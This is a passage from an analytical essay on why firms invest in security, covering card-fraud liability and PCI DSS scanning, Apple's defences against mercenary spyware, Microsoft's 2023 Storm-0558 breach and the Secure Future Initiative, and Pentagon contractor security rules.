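Remote fraud was still the larger problem in 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, published in December 2025, reports that it made up 54.3 percent of that year's losses on debit cards from large banks, compared with 17.5 percent for counterfeit cards. Total losses on these cards rose from 7.8 cents per $100 of spending in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023.

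In the same report, the banks' share of the losses fell from 59.8 percent in 2011 to 28.3 percent in 2023, while the merchants' share rose from 38.3 to 49.9 percent. The Federal Reserve attributes most of the merchants' increase to the growth of remote sales, where merchants have long borne much more of the fraud, rather than to the 2015 rule. Cardholders' share also rose, from under 1.8 percent to 21.8 percent, and was highest on prepaid cards.

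Liability for fraud gives a firm a reason to spend on security, but how much safety follows depends on what the firm can buy. Merchants bore about 65 percent of remote fraud losses in 2023, so they had a strong reason to prevent them, yet remote fraud remained the largest category. A shopkeeper who became liable in 2015 could buy a chip reader, a well-tested device that stopped most forgeries. An online merchant has no equally simple purchase to make, and stricter checks may drive away honest customers. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, each dollar she spends buys less protection.

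### The industry's own security standard

A shop can also lose card details that criminals use elsewhere. Its own loss may be small, since the fraud happens at other merchants and other people's banks. To deal with this outside loss, the card industry makes security a condition of taking cards.

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed a council that maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. It has 12 main requirements, divided into 79 more detailed ones, on matters such as passwords, networks and the storage of card numbers. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes how the industry enforces the standard. A merchant needs an account with a bank that collects card payments on its behalf, and to keep the account it must show the bank that it complies. The bank in turn must satisfy the card companies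 to remain a member of their networks. A merchant that refuses can lose the ability to take cards, which could force an online shop to close.

The checks are much weaker than the threat. Merchants with more than six million card transactions a year must always have an inspector visit, and those with between one and six million may need a visit. The rest fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pay a company to scan their website from outside.

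Rahaman and colleagues tested these scans by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle find from outside. They hired six scanning companies, four of which the council had approved. After each scan, they fixed only what the company told them to fix, then asked for another scan, until the shop got its certificate.

All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best, which the council had approved, left seven in place. The other three approved companies left between 15 and 18, and the two unapproved ones left 20 and 25. None of the six noticed that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection or that an attacker could type database commands into the login form.

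Price was a poor guide to quality. One approved company charged $2,995 a year, while another charged $495 and used the first company's scanning system. The researchers reported a single set of results for both. A merchant that mainly wants to keep its bank account has little reason to pay for a stricter scan, which would only give it more to fix. Buyers of an industry-run certificate for AI security could also be tempted to choose a less strict assessment.

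The scanners may have missed some flaws because testing for them thoroughly involves sending a website large amounts of strange input, which could disrupt a shop that is open for business. But that can't explain why they missed an unencrypted login page, which any visitor could notice in a browser.

Real shops did no better. Rahaman and colleagues ran their own, less intrusive scanner on 1,203 shopping websites and found that 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. They did not study inspectors' visits to large merchants, so those merchants may do better. However, Target was officially compliant when criminals stole its customers' card details in 2013.

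Contracts can thus make nearly every merchant buy a certificate without making most of them secure. The 2015 liability rule had an advantage because it tied the cost to the fraud itself, so a shop with a useless chip reader would still have lost the $600 television.

### Why this works for cards

American card networks counted 71.4 million fraudulent payments in 2016, worth an average of $105 each. With so many cases, a bank or a large retailer can estimate next year's losses fairly well and see whether a new precaution reduces them. The records show which card and which shop were involved, so firms can agree by contract who pays. Most firms can afford a loss of this size, and a refund more or less compensates the customer.

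Few of these conditions hold when a state steals secrets. A contract cannot assign a loss that nobody has noticed, and no refund can undo the theft of a weapon design. A court could order the firm to pay for the harm to others, but a firm with $1 billion in assets cannot pay for $10 billion of damage. Liability beyond its assets therefore gives the firm little more reason to spend on security than the risk of bankruptcy already did.

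## iPhones: hardening for the few customers whom states attack

Apple has spent years defending iPhones against intelligence services and their suppliers. It has done so even though spyware on iPhones harms few people and no rule like the card networks' makes Apple pay when a government spies on a journalist's phone. A firm that protected customers only against the attackers most of them have reason to expect would have stopped at thieves and ordinary criminals.

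### Spyware for governments

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells hacking software to governments. As Jeffrey Ladish described it in his 2024 talk, the customer enters a phone number and gets access to everything on that phone. Most attacks of this kind need the victim to tap a link. NSO's best-known attack, from 2021, was "zero-click", which means the victim did not have to do anything. The phone received a message with a document disguised as an image, and a flaw in the code that opened it let the attacker run a program. The message then disappeared, and the attacker could read messages, see the browsing history and record sound and video.

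Apple calls such products mercenary spyware. In its guide to the warnings it sends victims, Apple says these attacks cost millions of dollars and often target journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats. Radwan Mortada, a Lebanese journalist and filmmaker, told Smalley (2026, *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*) that attackers had used NSO's Pegasus spyware against his phone in 2017 and 2021. Apple warned him of another attack in the autumn of 2026.

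People like Mortada make up a tiny share of Apple's customers. Apple had more than 2.35 billion devices in use in 2025. It discloses how many countries it has warned people in, but not how many people it has warned. Even if it had warned 100,000 people, that would be one person for every 23,500 devices.

### Warnings and Lockdown Mode

Apple has sent these warnings several times a year since 2021. The April 2024 round went to 92 countries, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns Users in 92 Countries About Mercenary Spyware Attacks* (2024), and the August 2026 round went to 110. After the August round, Access Now, a digital rights group to which Apple refers victims, received a record number of requests for help, about 30 to 40 percent more than after a typical round. This may not mean that attacks had increased, because Apple had started to show the warning on the phone's lock screen, where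 it is much harder to miss, according to Gizmodo's *Apple Is Sending Out a Huge Wave of Spyware Warnings*. A warning means that somebody attacked the phone, not necessarily that the attack worked.

Apple (2022) announced Lockdown Mode in July of that year for "the very small number of users who face grave, targeted threats". It's a setting that anyone can switch on, and it protects the phone mainly by removing things that an attacker could use. Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* lists what the user gives up:

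- The phone blocks most message attachments other than certain images, videos and audio, and it doesn't show link previews.
- FaceTime calls get through only from people whom the user has called in the past 30 days.
- Some websites load slowly or don't work properly, because the browser blocks complex web technologies.
- Shared photo albums disappear, and so does Game Center.
- The phone won't join insecure Wi-Fi networks automatically or use old 2G mobile networks.
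- An employer can't enrol the phone in its device management system, although a phone that it enrolled earlier stays enrolled.

Ordinary calls and plain text messages still work. According to Access Now's *Information about Apple Lockdown Mode*, some of these limits close routes that attackers had used successfully. The group also notes that many of the people it helps can't afford an Apple device.

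Lockdown Mode is only weak evidence against the claim that firms set security to suit their typical customer. Apple had to design and maintain it, but much of the burden is the inconvenience to people who turn it on, and users who don't fear spies can ignore it.

### Rewards for reported flaws

Apple also pays outsiders who find and report flaws. From 2020 to 2025 it paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers, an average of roughly $44,000 each. It raised its top rewards in November 2025.

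| Type of attack | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attack, victim does nothing | $1 million | $2 million |
| Remote attack, victim clicks once | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Wireless attack from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Attack on a locked phone in the attacker's hands | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Escape from an app's restrictions into the core of the system | $150,000 | $500,000 |

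Bonuses for defeating Lockdown Mode or finding flaws in test versions of Apple's software can take the total above $5 million, though Apple said this was neither easy nor likely, according to SecurityWeek. The top rewards are for complete attacks of the kind that spyware firms sell, and Apple lowered rewards for methods that real attackers seldom use. Apple was paying for information about one kind of attacker, which most of its customers will never face.

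### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple's most expensive defence is probably Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which it introduced with the iPhone 17 in 2025. MIE protects against memory corruption, a kind of flaw that known spyware attacks on iPhones, Windows and Android all exploit.

If a badly written app sets aside space for 100 characters and an attacker sends 120, the last 20 spill into the neighbouring block of memory, where they may overwrite something important. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains how the new chips prevent this. The system gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and the chip checks that every request to use the block carries the same tag. The 101st character would land in a block with a different tag, so the chip rejects the request and the system can shut the app down. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, which stops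 attacks that rely on an old reference to it.

Apple worked on this for five years. That much chip design was almost certainly expensive, but Apple has not published the cost. It says it devoted more of the chip to security than ever before, including processor area, speed and memory. Calif, an outside group of security researchers, guessed that the project had cost "probably billions of dollars".

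Apple's own security researchers attacked MIE throughout its development. They tried to make real spyware attacks from earlier years work against it, replacing the flaws that no longer worked with new ones, but could not rebuild any of the attacks. A few kinds of memory flaw still get through, but Apple considers them extremely rare and seldom useful for a complete attack.

Apple ran these tests on its own product, so outside results are better evidence. In May 2026 Calif announced an attack that works despite MIE on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* quotes the researchers as saying that they start as an ordinary user of the machine and end with complete control of it. A spy would still need another way to get onto the machine first, and an iPhone may be harder to attack than a Mac. But Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped the researchers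 find the flaws and build the attack. If AI makes this work much cheaper, Apple's defences will raise attackers' costs by less than Apple planned.

MIE is always on, and the phone's owner doesn't notice it. Google had earlier offered a similar protection on Android phones, but only to people who joined its programme for at-risk users. Apple says its work in this area is aimed "primarily at the mercenary spyware and surveillance industry", yet it put the result into every new iPhone.

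### Attacks that still succeed

State-grade attacks on iPhones continued to work in 2025 and 2026, and some of the tools spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces one attack kit through three users. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in Ukrainian websites to attack selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on fake finance websites, where it attacked any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone and searched for the phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets.

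Coruna contained 23 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and worked on iPhone software released from 2019 to 2023. Owners who had installed Apple's updates were safe, but iVerify, a mobile security company, estimated that a single campaign had compromised tens of thousands of phones, according to Jacobs's *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data*. Apple had written in 2025 that no widespread malware attack on the iPhone had ever succeeded. iVerify called Coruna the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones and iPads, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits Across Five Chains* (2026).

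Another kit, DarkSword, worked on much newer software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several spyware vendors and suspected state attackers had used it since at least November 2025, against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The kit gave them full control of phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7, and version 18.7 had come out only in September 2025. Apple fixed the last of the six flaws that DarkSword exploited with iOS 26.3.

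The DarkSword exploit kit shows that state-level attackers could still break into iPhones in late 2025. The kit did not support iOS 26, which the iPhone 17 shipped with, so it is not evidence that the iPhone 17's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) fails.

Lockdown Mode seems to have held up better, at least against Coruna. The kit checks whether the phone is in Lockdown Mode and stops if it is. The kit's makers may have been unable to bypass the restrictions, or they may have wanted to avoid the users most likely to have their phones examined.

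### What an exploit price can tell

Exploit prices seem to be a simple measure of how well a phone is protected. If Apple has to offer $2 million for a zero-click attack, such an attack must be hard to build, and a phone that costs $2 million to break into is safer than one that costs $20,000 to break into. Apple argues that its new defences have made working attacks much harder to develop, and gives this as a reason for paying more.

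The price is a poor guide to what an attacker pays to hack one person. A spyware firm builds an attack once and can use it for many customers and many victims until somebody discovers it. A $2 million attack that works on 20 people before Apple fixes the flaw costs $100,000 per victim. If criminals later use it on 20,000 unpatched phones, it costs $100 per victim even at the original price, and they may have paid far less. Google doesn't know how Coruna changed hands but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

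Apple's figures are also maximum rewards, not sale prices. A researcher may accept less from Apple than from a spyware firm because she wants the flaw fixed or doesn't want to help a government spy on dissidents. A price can also rise because more governments want to buy, even if the phone is no harder to attack. So the doubling of the top reward in 2025 doesn't mean iPhones had become twice as secure.

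### Why Apple pays

The simplest explanation is that Apple builds a software defence once and can then copy it to every phone. Suppose that MIE cost $2 billion and that Apple puts it into 500 million phones. That is $4 per phone. If Apple sold it only to the 50,000 owners whom a state might attack, it would have to charge each of them $40,000, and buying the special phone would mark them as people with something to hide. (Apart from the guess at "billions", these numbers are invented.)

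If this explanation is right, we would expect Apple to give everyone the protections that nobody notices and make the inconvenient ones optional, as it has done with MIE and Lockdown Mode respectively. Shared defences probably also help ordinary users. When Ladish asked his audience in 2024 who had noticed malware or a similar problem on their computers in the past year, very few raised their hands. He thought half would have in 2000, and he credited the difference to work by Microsoft, Google, Apple and others on their software.

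But the low cost per phone doesn't explain why Apple thought the protection was worth even $4. It could have used the same chip area to improve the camera or make games run faster. Google's software also runs on a vast number of phones, yet Google made its version of memory tagging optional. This difference may be partly because Apple designs both the chip and the operating system, so it could keep the loss of speed small, whereas other companies make most Android phones.

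The few targets may matter because other buyers take notice of them. Journalists and politicians can damage a brand more than most dissatisfied customers can. A company that buys 10,000 phones may also care a great deal about the ten that its directors carry. In *New iOS Exploit "DarkSword" and a New Era of Mobile Security*, the lawyers Shaheen, Shively and colleagues (2026) warn businesses that one hacked phone can create serious legal exposure, because it may hold passwords, messages and financial information. Apple advertises defences that most people will never need, as one would expect if it had such buyers in mind, but it would probably advertise them whatever its reason for building them. Sales that rose or fell with news about spyware would be better evidence.

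Apple might also have expected state tools to reach criminals, who threaten everyone. This has now happened. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) describe a criminal operation that bought ordinary online advertisements to lead people to pages that attack iPhones with Coruna, DarkSword and other kits. Between May and November 2026 they linked more than 480 web domains to it, with targets in over 47 countries. Criminals accounted for most of the iPhone spyware detections in a security report covered by AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026). In *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов*, Antipov (2026) puts their share of infections at three quarters. Such counts probably understate spying by states, because an attack on thousands of people is easier to detect than an attack on one.

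The spread of such tools to criminals gives Apple a reason to keep spending, but it explains less well why Apple started. Apple began work on MIE around 2020 and released Lockdown Mode in 2022, years before anyone saw criminals use these tools widely against iPhones. In 2025 it still wrote that mercenary spyware was the only source of the system-level attacks it observed. Apple's engineers may well have had the risk of spread in mind, since others had stolen EternalBlue, a Windows exploit attributed to the US National Security Agency, and used it in the NotPetya attack. But Apple's own account of MIE gives spyware as the main reason.

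Apple's concern for its reputation fits some of the dates better. The company started its warnings in 2021, sued NSO and announced a $10 million grant for spyware researchers that November, and released Lockdown Mode the following year. These steps look like a response to the bad publicity around Pegasus. MIE was already under way by then, so the scandal can't have started it, though it may have helped sustain its funding. The warnings fit this explanation a little less well, because a company that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to tell people in 110 countries that somebody had tried to hack their iPhones, when most of them would never have found out. Fear of being sued explains even less, because Apple was the plaintiff in the NSO case.

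Shared cost explains the most, though not everything. When the cost of a large project is spread across many customers, a small benefit per customer is enough to pay for it, whether that benefit comes from reputation, business buyers or protection against future crime.

### Whether the case refutes the claim

Apple is a clear counterexample to the claim that a firm protects its products only against the attackers its typical customer faces. Few of Apple's customers face state-level attackers, and no law or contract appears to require Lockdown Mode or MIE, but Apple paid for both.

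A wider version of the claim is still plausible, in which a firm will defend against the attackers of its most exposed customers if the defence burdens its other customers very little. Without that condition, the claim could explain any amount of spending, because almost every popular product has a few users who interest a foreign government. With it, the claim would be wrong if Apple forced Lockdown Mode on everyone, or if firms with equally large markets regularly left out protections that would burden other customers just as little.

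The wider claim is also more limited than it may seem. Apple aimed to make spyware much more expensive, not to stop every state willing to pay, and DarkSword's users were still breaking into iPhones after Apple had spent five years on MIE. Apple's method also depends on copying the same code into as many as 500 million phones, and a company can't copy a guard, a background check on an employee or a separate network for its secrets in that way.

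## Microsoft's cloud: state attackers and customers who cannot easily leave

Microsoft's cloud stores email and documents for many governments, which gives foreign intelligence services a reason to attack it. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials, and a government inquiry concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. The breach is surprising if firms protect customers against the attackers those customers expect, because governments expect attacks from other states.

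### The worms of 2001 and the halt of 2002

Microsoft had made security its first priority once before. In the summer of 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), infected more than 300,000 machines in two weeks, including some at the US Department of Defense. Microsoft received so many calls for help with security incidents that it bussed engineers to its customer support centre.

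Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) names the Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You" attacks as the reason Bill Gates, the company's chairman, sent all staff a memo on 15 January 2002. At the time, a spokesman denied that the memo responded to any particular incident, according to CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* (2002).

Gates gave a commercial reason in the memo, which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). He wrote that great features "won't matter unless customers trust our software", and that some companies were slow to do business online because computers were not reliable enough. If staff had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he told them to fix the problem.

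Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows. A Microsoft employee told DevX, a site for programmers, that about four people trained 8,500 colleagues in ten sessions in the last week of January. From 1 February, everyone who worked on Windows looked for security flaws. *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002) reported that the halt lasted nearly two months and cost at least $100 million.

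The halt may have saved Microsoft money. In CERIAS's *What security push?*, a writer at Purdue University's security centre recalled a Microsoft employee saying that each major flaw often cost the company close to $1 million in staff time, product changes and help for customers. The writer could not confirm the figure. If it is right, preventing about 100 such flaws would have covered the cost of the halt.

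Worms disrupt customers' work, and customers know whose software let the worm in, but a spy who quietly reads their email prompts few calls to the support centre.

### The intrusion of 2023

The fullest account of the 2023 intrusion is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board brought together government officials and private experts to investigate major cyber incidents. It attributed the intrusion to a China-affiliated spying group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558.

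The group got into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, US ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the officials whose email it read were preparing the secretary of state's visit to Beijing.

Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's computers use to confirm that a user has signed in. A second flaw in Microsoft's systems allowed the key to open almost any mailbox in its email service. The group opened very few mailboxes, much as the SolarWinds attackers had ignored most of the organisations they could enter. Nine months after discovering the theft, Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key.

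Microsoft had long had reason to expect such an attack. Investigators linked Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secrets behind the login codes of RSA, a security company. These earlier attacks are evidence of the threats Microsoft's customers faced, independent of which threats Microsoft chose to protect them from.

### The decisions the Board blamed

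The Board found that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It blamed a series of decisions, some made years earlier.

Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys manually and infrequently. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this manual work, Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether. It had automated the job for business accounts but not for consumer accounts, and it had no system to alert staff when a key was too old.

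An outage can anger millions of customers within minutes, but customers cannot see that a key is out of date. A manager whom customers judge by whether their email works therefore has a strong reason to avoid another outage and a weak one to finish the automation. This may explain the decision better than indifference to security does.

The stolen key should have opened only consumers' mailboxes. But customers had asked for a common service covering consumer and business accounts, and Microsoft supplied it without properly updating the software that distinguished consumer keys from business keys. This error exposed the State Department's email.

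Microsoft had also connected an infected laptop to its own network. The laptop belonged to an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft bought in 2020, and Storm-0558 used it to get into Microsoft's network in 2021. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the later theft but has found no direct evidence.

Other cloud companies had done more. Google rebuilt its sign-in systems after the 2009 attack, and Amazon and Oracle also had protections that Microsoft lacked. The Board learned this largely from the companies themselves, which had an interest in looking better than a rival. But it listed eight measures that would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion, and found each in use at at least one major provider.

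The Board also criticised what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the key was stolen. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an essential part of this explanation, and admitted this to the Board in November. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. For most of those six months, customers who wanted to judge whether Microsoft had fixed the problem were relying on an explanation that Microsoft knew it could not support.

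Any company's decisions look worse once investigators know which of them led to a breach. The Board partly allowed for this, writing that each failing might be understandable on its own. It based its verdict on the number of failings and on Microsoft's importance to more than a billion customers.

### Detailed logs for an extra fee

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because the department had paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of access to its mailboxes. Its staff had written their own alarm, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which searched the log for unusual activity. According to the Board, few if any of the other victims had bought this licence.

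Microsoft had plausible commercial reasons to charge extra for detailed logs. The logs take up storage, and most customers never look at them, but a customer such as a foreign ministry wants them and can afford them. By putting them in an expensive package, Microsoft could earn more from customers who feared spies without raising the price for small businesses.

But the State Department's log also helped 21 organisations that had not paid for one, because its alarm led Microsoft to the other victims. A customer deciding whether to buy the log has no reason to count the benefit to others, so too few customers will buy it. Logs are also one of the few ways a customer can find out that its supplier has failed, so the supplier faces less pressure to improve when most customers go without them.

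During the investigation, Microsoft turned on detailed logging for victims that lacked it, but the logs covered only what happened from then on. The Commerce Department could not see what the intruders had already done in its mailboxes.

The Board wrote in its 2024 report that Microsoft had charged for such logs "until recently". It recommended that every cloud provider supply them free and keep them for at least six months. Free logs will probably help large customers most. Few organisations had analysed this log in detail, and the Board thought smaller ones would find it difficult to do so.

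### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, four months after it disclosed the intrusion. By April 2025 it had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is more than 20 times the working time of the 2002 halt. Assuming an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the work would have cost about $6 billion. In a February press release, Microsoft (2026) put the number at 35,000 engineers.

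These totals don't show how much of the work was new, since a company this large would have had many people working on security anyway. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, on the technology site Thurrott, rejected Microsoft's claim that this was the largest security effort in history, because Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products as it had in 2002. The Board had urged Microsoft to consider putting off new features until security had improved substantially.

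Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that the company would also make security part of performance reviews across the company (Smith, 2024, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). Reviews usually affect pay and promotion, so this gives managers a personal reason to finish security work that customers never see.

By July 2026, phishing-resistant sign-in methods protected 99.97 percent of user-device pairs at Microsoft, according to the company's *Securing our future* (2026). Microsoft had also removed 1.4 million unused apps, ended public access to more than 732,000 resources, and blocked 83 percent of its automated software build systems from fetching components from unapproved sources.

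Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The initiative had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). If that number has not changed, the other ten have made less progress.

All these figures come from Microsoft, and they measure work done, not whether an attack by a state would fail. High percentages can mislead because an intruder needs only one way in. If Microsoft had a million combinations of user and device, 99.97 percent coverage would still leave 300 without the stronger sign-in. A better measure would be the share of realistic attacks by hired experts that succeed each year.

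Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, gave a more favourable view from outside Microsoft. He wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen the company make a significant effort to replace outdated technology and improve basic security.

### State attacks since 2024

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another state group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, had read highly sensitive corporate email. The US government has attributed the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft later said that the group had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Board took the incident as a sign that Microsoft still did not give security enough priority. But the Secure Future Initiative was only two months old, so the incident is weak evidence of whether the initiative works.

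Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, reports that in October 2026 a Chinese state-aligned group broke into ConnectWise, which supplies software for managing other firms' computers. The group then tried to sign in to the Microsoft cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute and using an AI tool to speed up the work. Most attempts failed, but in some cases the group gained privileged access in under three hours.

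Microsoft said that the attackers had not breached its own systems or exploited a flaw in its products. It has an interest in saying so, but ConnectWise also acknowledged that the attackers had got into its own applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). Even much stronger defences at Microsoft could not fully protect a customer who had given a weaker supplier access to its account.

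### Why the government stayed

The clearest evidence on whether customers left comes from the US government, which had suffered badly in 2023 and has more bargaining power than almost any other buyer.

Federal agencies rely on a programme called FedRAMP to check the security of cloud services. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP had approved GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data, despite years of concerns about its security. The reviewers mainly complained that Microsoft had not documented the service's security properly. This left them with a "lack of confidence" in their ability to assess it, but does not prove that the service was insecure.

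The reviewers had spent 480 hours and 18 technical sessions on GCC High over nearly five years, according to Kiteworks' *The Federal Government Just Told You Its Cloud Security Process Is Broken* (2026). Kiteworks, which sells its own data-security products, concluded that the government could not reject the service because too many agencies already depended on it.

FedRAMP attached a kind of "buyer beware" notice to its approval, but the approval still helped Microsoft expand a government business worth billions of dollars, according to a ProPublica article excerpted in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026). The government had seen a serious failure at first hand and kept buying, although we can't infer from one large customer how many smaller ones left.

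One explanation is switching costs, which are the costs of changing supplier on top of the new supplier's price. An agency that leaves Microsoft must move its old files, retrain its staff, rebuild software that depends on Microsoft's and perhaps run two systems side by side for a year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 10,000 staff and that moving costs $2,000 for each of them, or $20 million. A serious breach would cost the agency $50 million. The chance of one is 5 percent a year with its present supplier and 2 percent with a rival that charges the same price. The agency expects to use whichever system it chooses for eight years. Ignoring interest, it gains from moving only if

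T × (p₁ − p₂) × L > C

Here T is the number of years, p₁ and p₂ are the yearly chances of a breach with the old and new suppliers, L is the agency's loss from a breach, and C is the cost of moving. The left side is 8 × 0.03 × $50 million, or $12 million. This is less than the cost of moving, so the agency stays, although it knows the rival is safer. Its present supplier could let the yearly chance of a breach rise to 7 percent before the agency would gain by leaving.

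A new customer with nothing to move would choose the rival at once, so competition for new customers puts some pressure on a supplier. That pressure is much weaker when most large organisations have already chosen a supplier. Leaving Microsoft may also remove only part of an agency's risk, because messages to colleagues at other agencies would still end up in Microsoft's cloud.

In Gordon and Loeb's terms, switching costs keep a supplier's potential loss low, because a breach costs it few sales.

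Customers also had trouble seeing the danger. They could not check the age of Microsoft's keys, and the Board noted that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws they can fix without the customer's help. This is a form of the lemons problem, in which buyers cannot reward better security because they cannot tell which products have it.

These customers could neither see the weakness nor easily leave, so the case is not a clean counterexample to the claim about customers. It fits the narrower version of that claim, in which customers must be able to make the firm care. It also suggests that having important customers with dangerous enemies is not enough to produce strong security.

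It is less obvious why Microsoft then spent so much on the Secure Future Initiative. The timing suggests public and political pressure. The government announced the Board's review in August 2023, three months before the initiative began, and in June 2024 Congress questioned Smith at a hearing called "A Cascade of Security Failures". A government that cannot easily leave a supplier can still investigate it, embarrass it, or make security a condition of future purchases. Microsoft may also have wanted to reassure new customers, and after January 2024 the theft of its own email gave it another reason to improve security.

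### Would any company of Microsoft's size be breached?

Smith accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report, but also asked the government to impose "consequences" on states that hack US systems, according to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024). The request is reasonable because no company can arrest or punish a foreign intelligence officer.

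A defender of Microsoft could go further and argue that any company holding so many governments' secrets would eventually be breached, because states attack it constantly and need to succeed only once. Google, which the Board holds up as an example, was itself breached in 2009. Some of RAND's experts were equally pessimistic about defence against leading states. The lack of a known breach of this kind at Microsoft's rivals also proves little, because the State Department detected this one only because it had bought a log that few other customers had.

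The argument is convincing about breaches in general but much weaker about this one. Size makes a company a bigger target, but it also lowers the cost of defence per customer, as with Apple's protections for the iPhone. If automatic key replacement had cost Microsoft $100 million (an invented figure), that would have been about ten cents for each of its billion customers, who would hardly have noticed the difference. Microsoft did not make that change, while Apple paid for a far more ambitious defence. So a low cost per customer cannot be the whole reason a firm protects the few customers whom states attack.

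Storm-0558 may have needed great skill to steal the key. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, including a secret quantum computer that could break its encryption. But if Microsoft had retired the key in 2021 as planned, the group could not have used it in 2023, however they got it.

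## Defence contractors: security as a condition of sale

The US Department of Defense expects foreign states to try to steal its weapon designs, and it can refuse to buy from firms with weak security. If any customer's demands can make firms defend themselves against states, the department's should.

### The F-35 and its suppliers

Many companies work together to build the F-35 fighter jet. In his 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish said that the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the jet's intellectual property alone, and that China had stolen many of the designs and used them to build a similar fighter. He said the attackers first broke into slightly less secure companies, then used that access to reach others.

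Ladish gave no source for this, and the claim that China copied the aircraft is weaker than the claim that it stole designs. Investigators can often tell from a company's computers that somebody copied files. It is much harder to show how far the files helped a foreign designer, because two fighters built for the same job may look alike anyway.

Attackers could plausibly reach any large weapons programme through its suppliers. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that even small suppliers may hold critical data or connect to larger defence networks. As an invented example, suppose that 100 suppliers each hold part of a design and each have an independent 2 percent chance of a breach each year. The chance that at least one is breached in a year is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Perfect security at the main contractor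 would hardly change that figure, but halving the risk at every supplier would lower it to 63 percent.

A machine shop with 20 employees has little reason of its own to halve its risk of being spied on. If a spy copies its drawing of a fuel pump, the shop still has the drawing and the order, and the military bears nearly all the loss. The buyer can give the shop a reason by making security a condition of the next order.

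### The clause and the firms' own word

The Pentagon makes security a condition of sale through a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The clause matters most for firms that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as technical drawings that are not secret but that the government wants to keep from the public. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review*, it requires "adequate security", which includes following a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Contractors must also report cyber incidents, preserve copies of the affected systems and put the clause into certain subcontracts, so it can apply to suppliers that have no contract with the Pentagon.

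Contractors with controlled unclassified information have had to follow the NIST standard since 2017, which includes staff training, two-factor authentication and monitoring. But for eight years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance. In 2022 its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and, according to CSIS, found all ten in violation.

Ten firms are a small sample, but if even a fifth of all contractors had complied fully, a random sample of ten would have included at least one compliant firm about 89 percent of the time. Some violations may have been minor.

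Self-reporting also puts honest firms at a disadvantage. Suppose that two shops can each do a job for $1 million and that meeting the standard adds $100,000. The shop that meets the standard bids $1.1 million. The other falsely claims to meet it, bids $1 million and wins. The Pentagon receives the same assurance from both, so it has the same lemons problem as router buyers, even though it knows which attackers it fears.

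### Three levels and an outside audit

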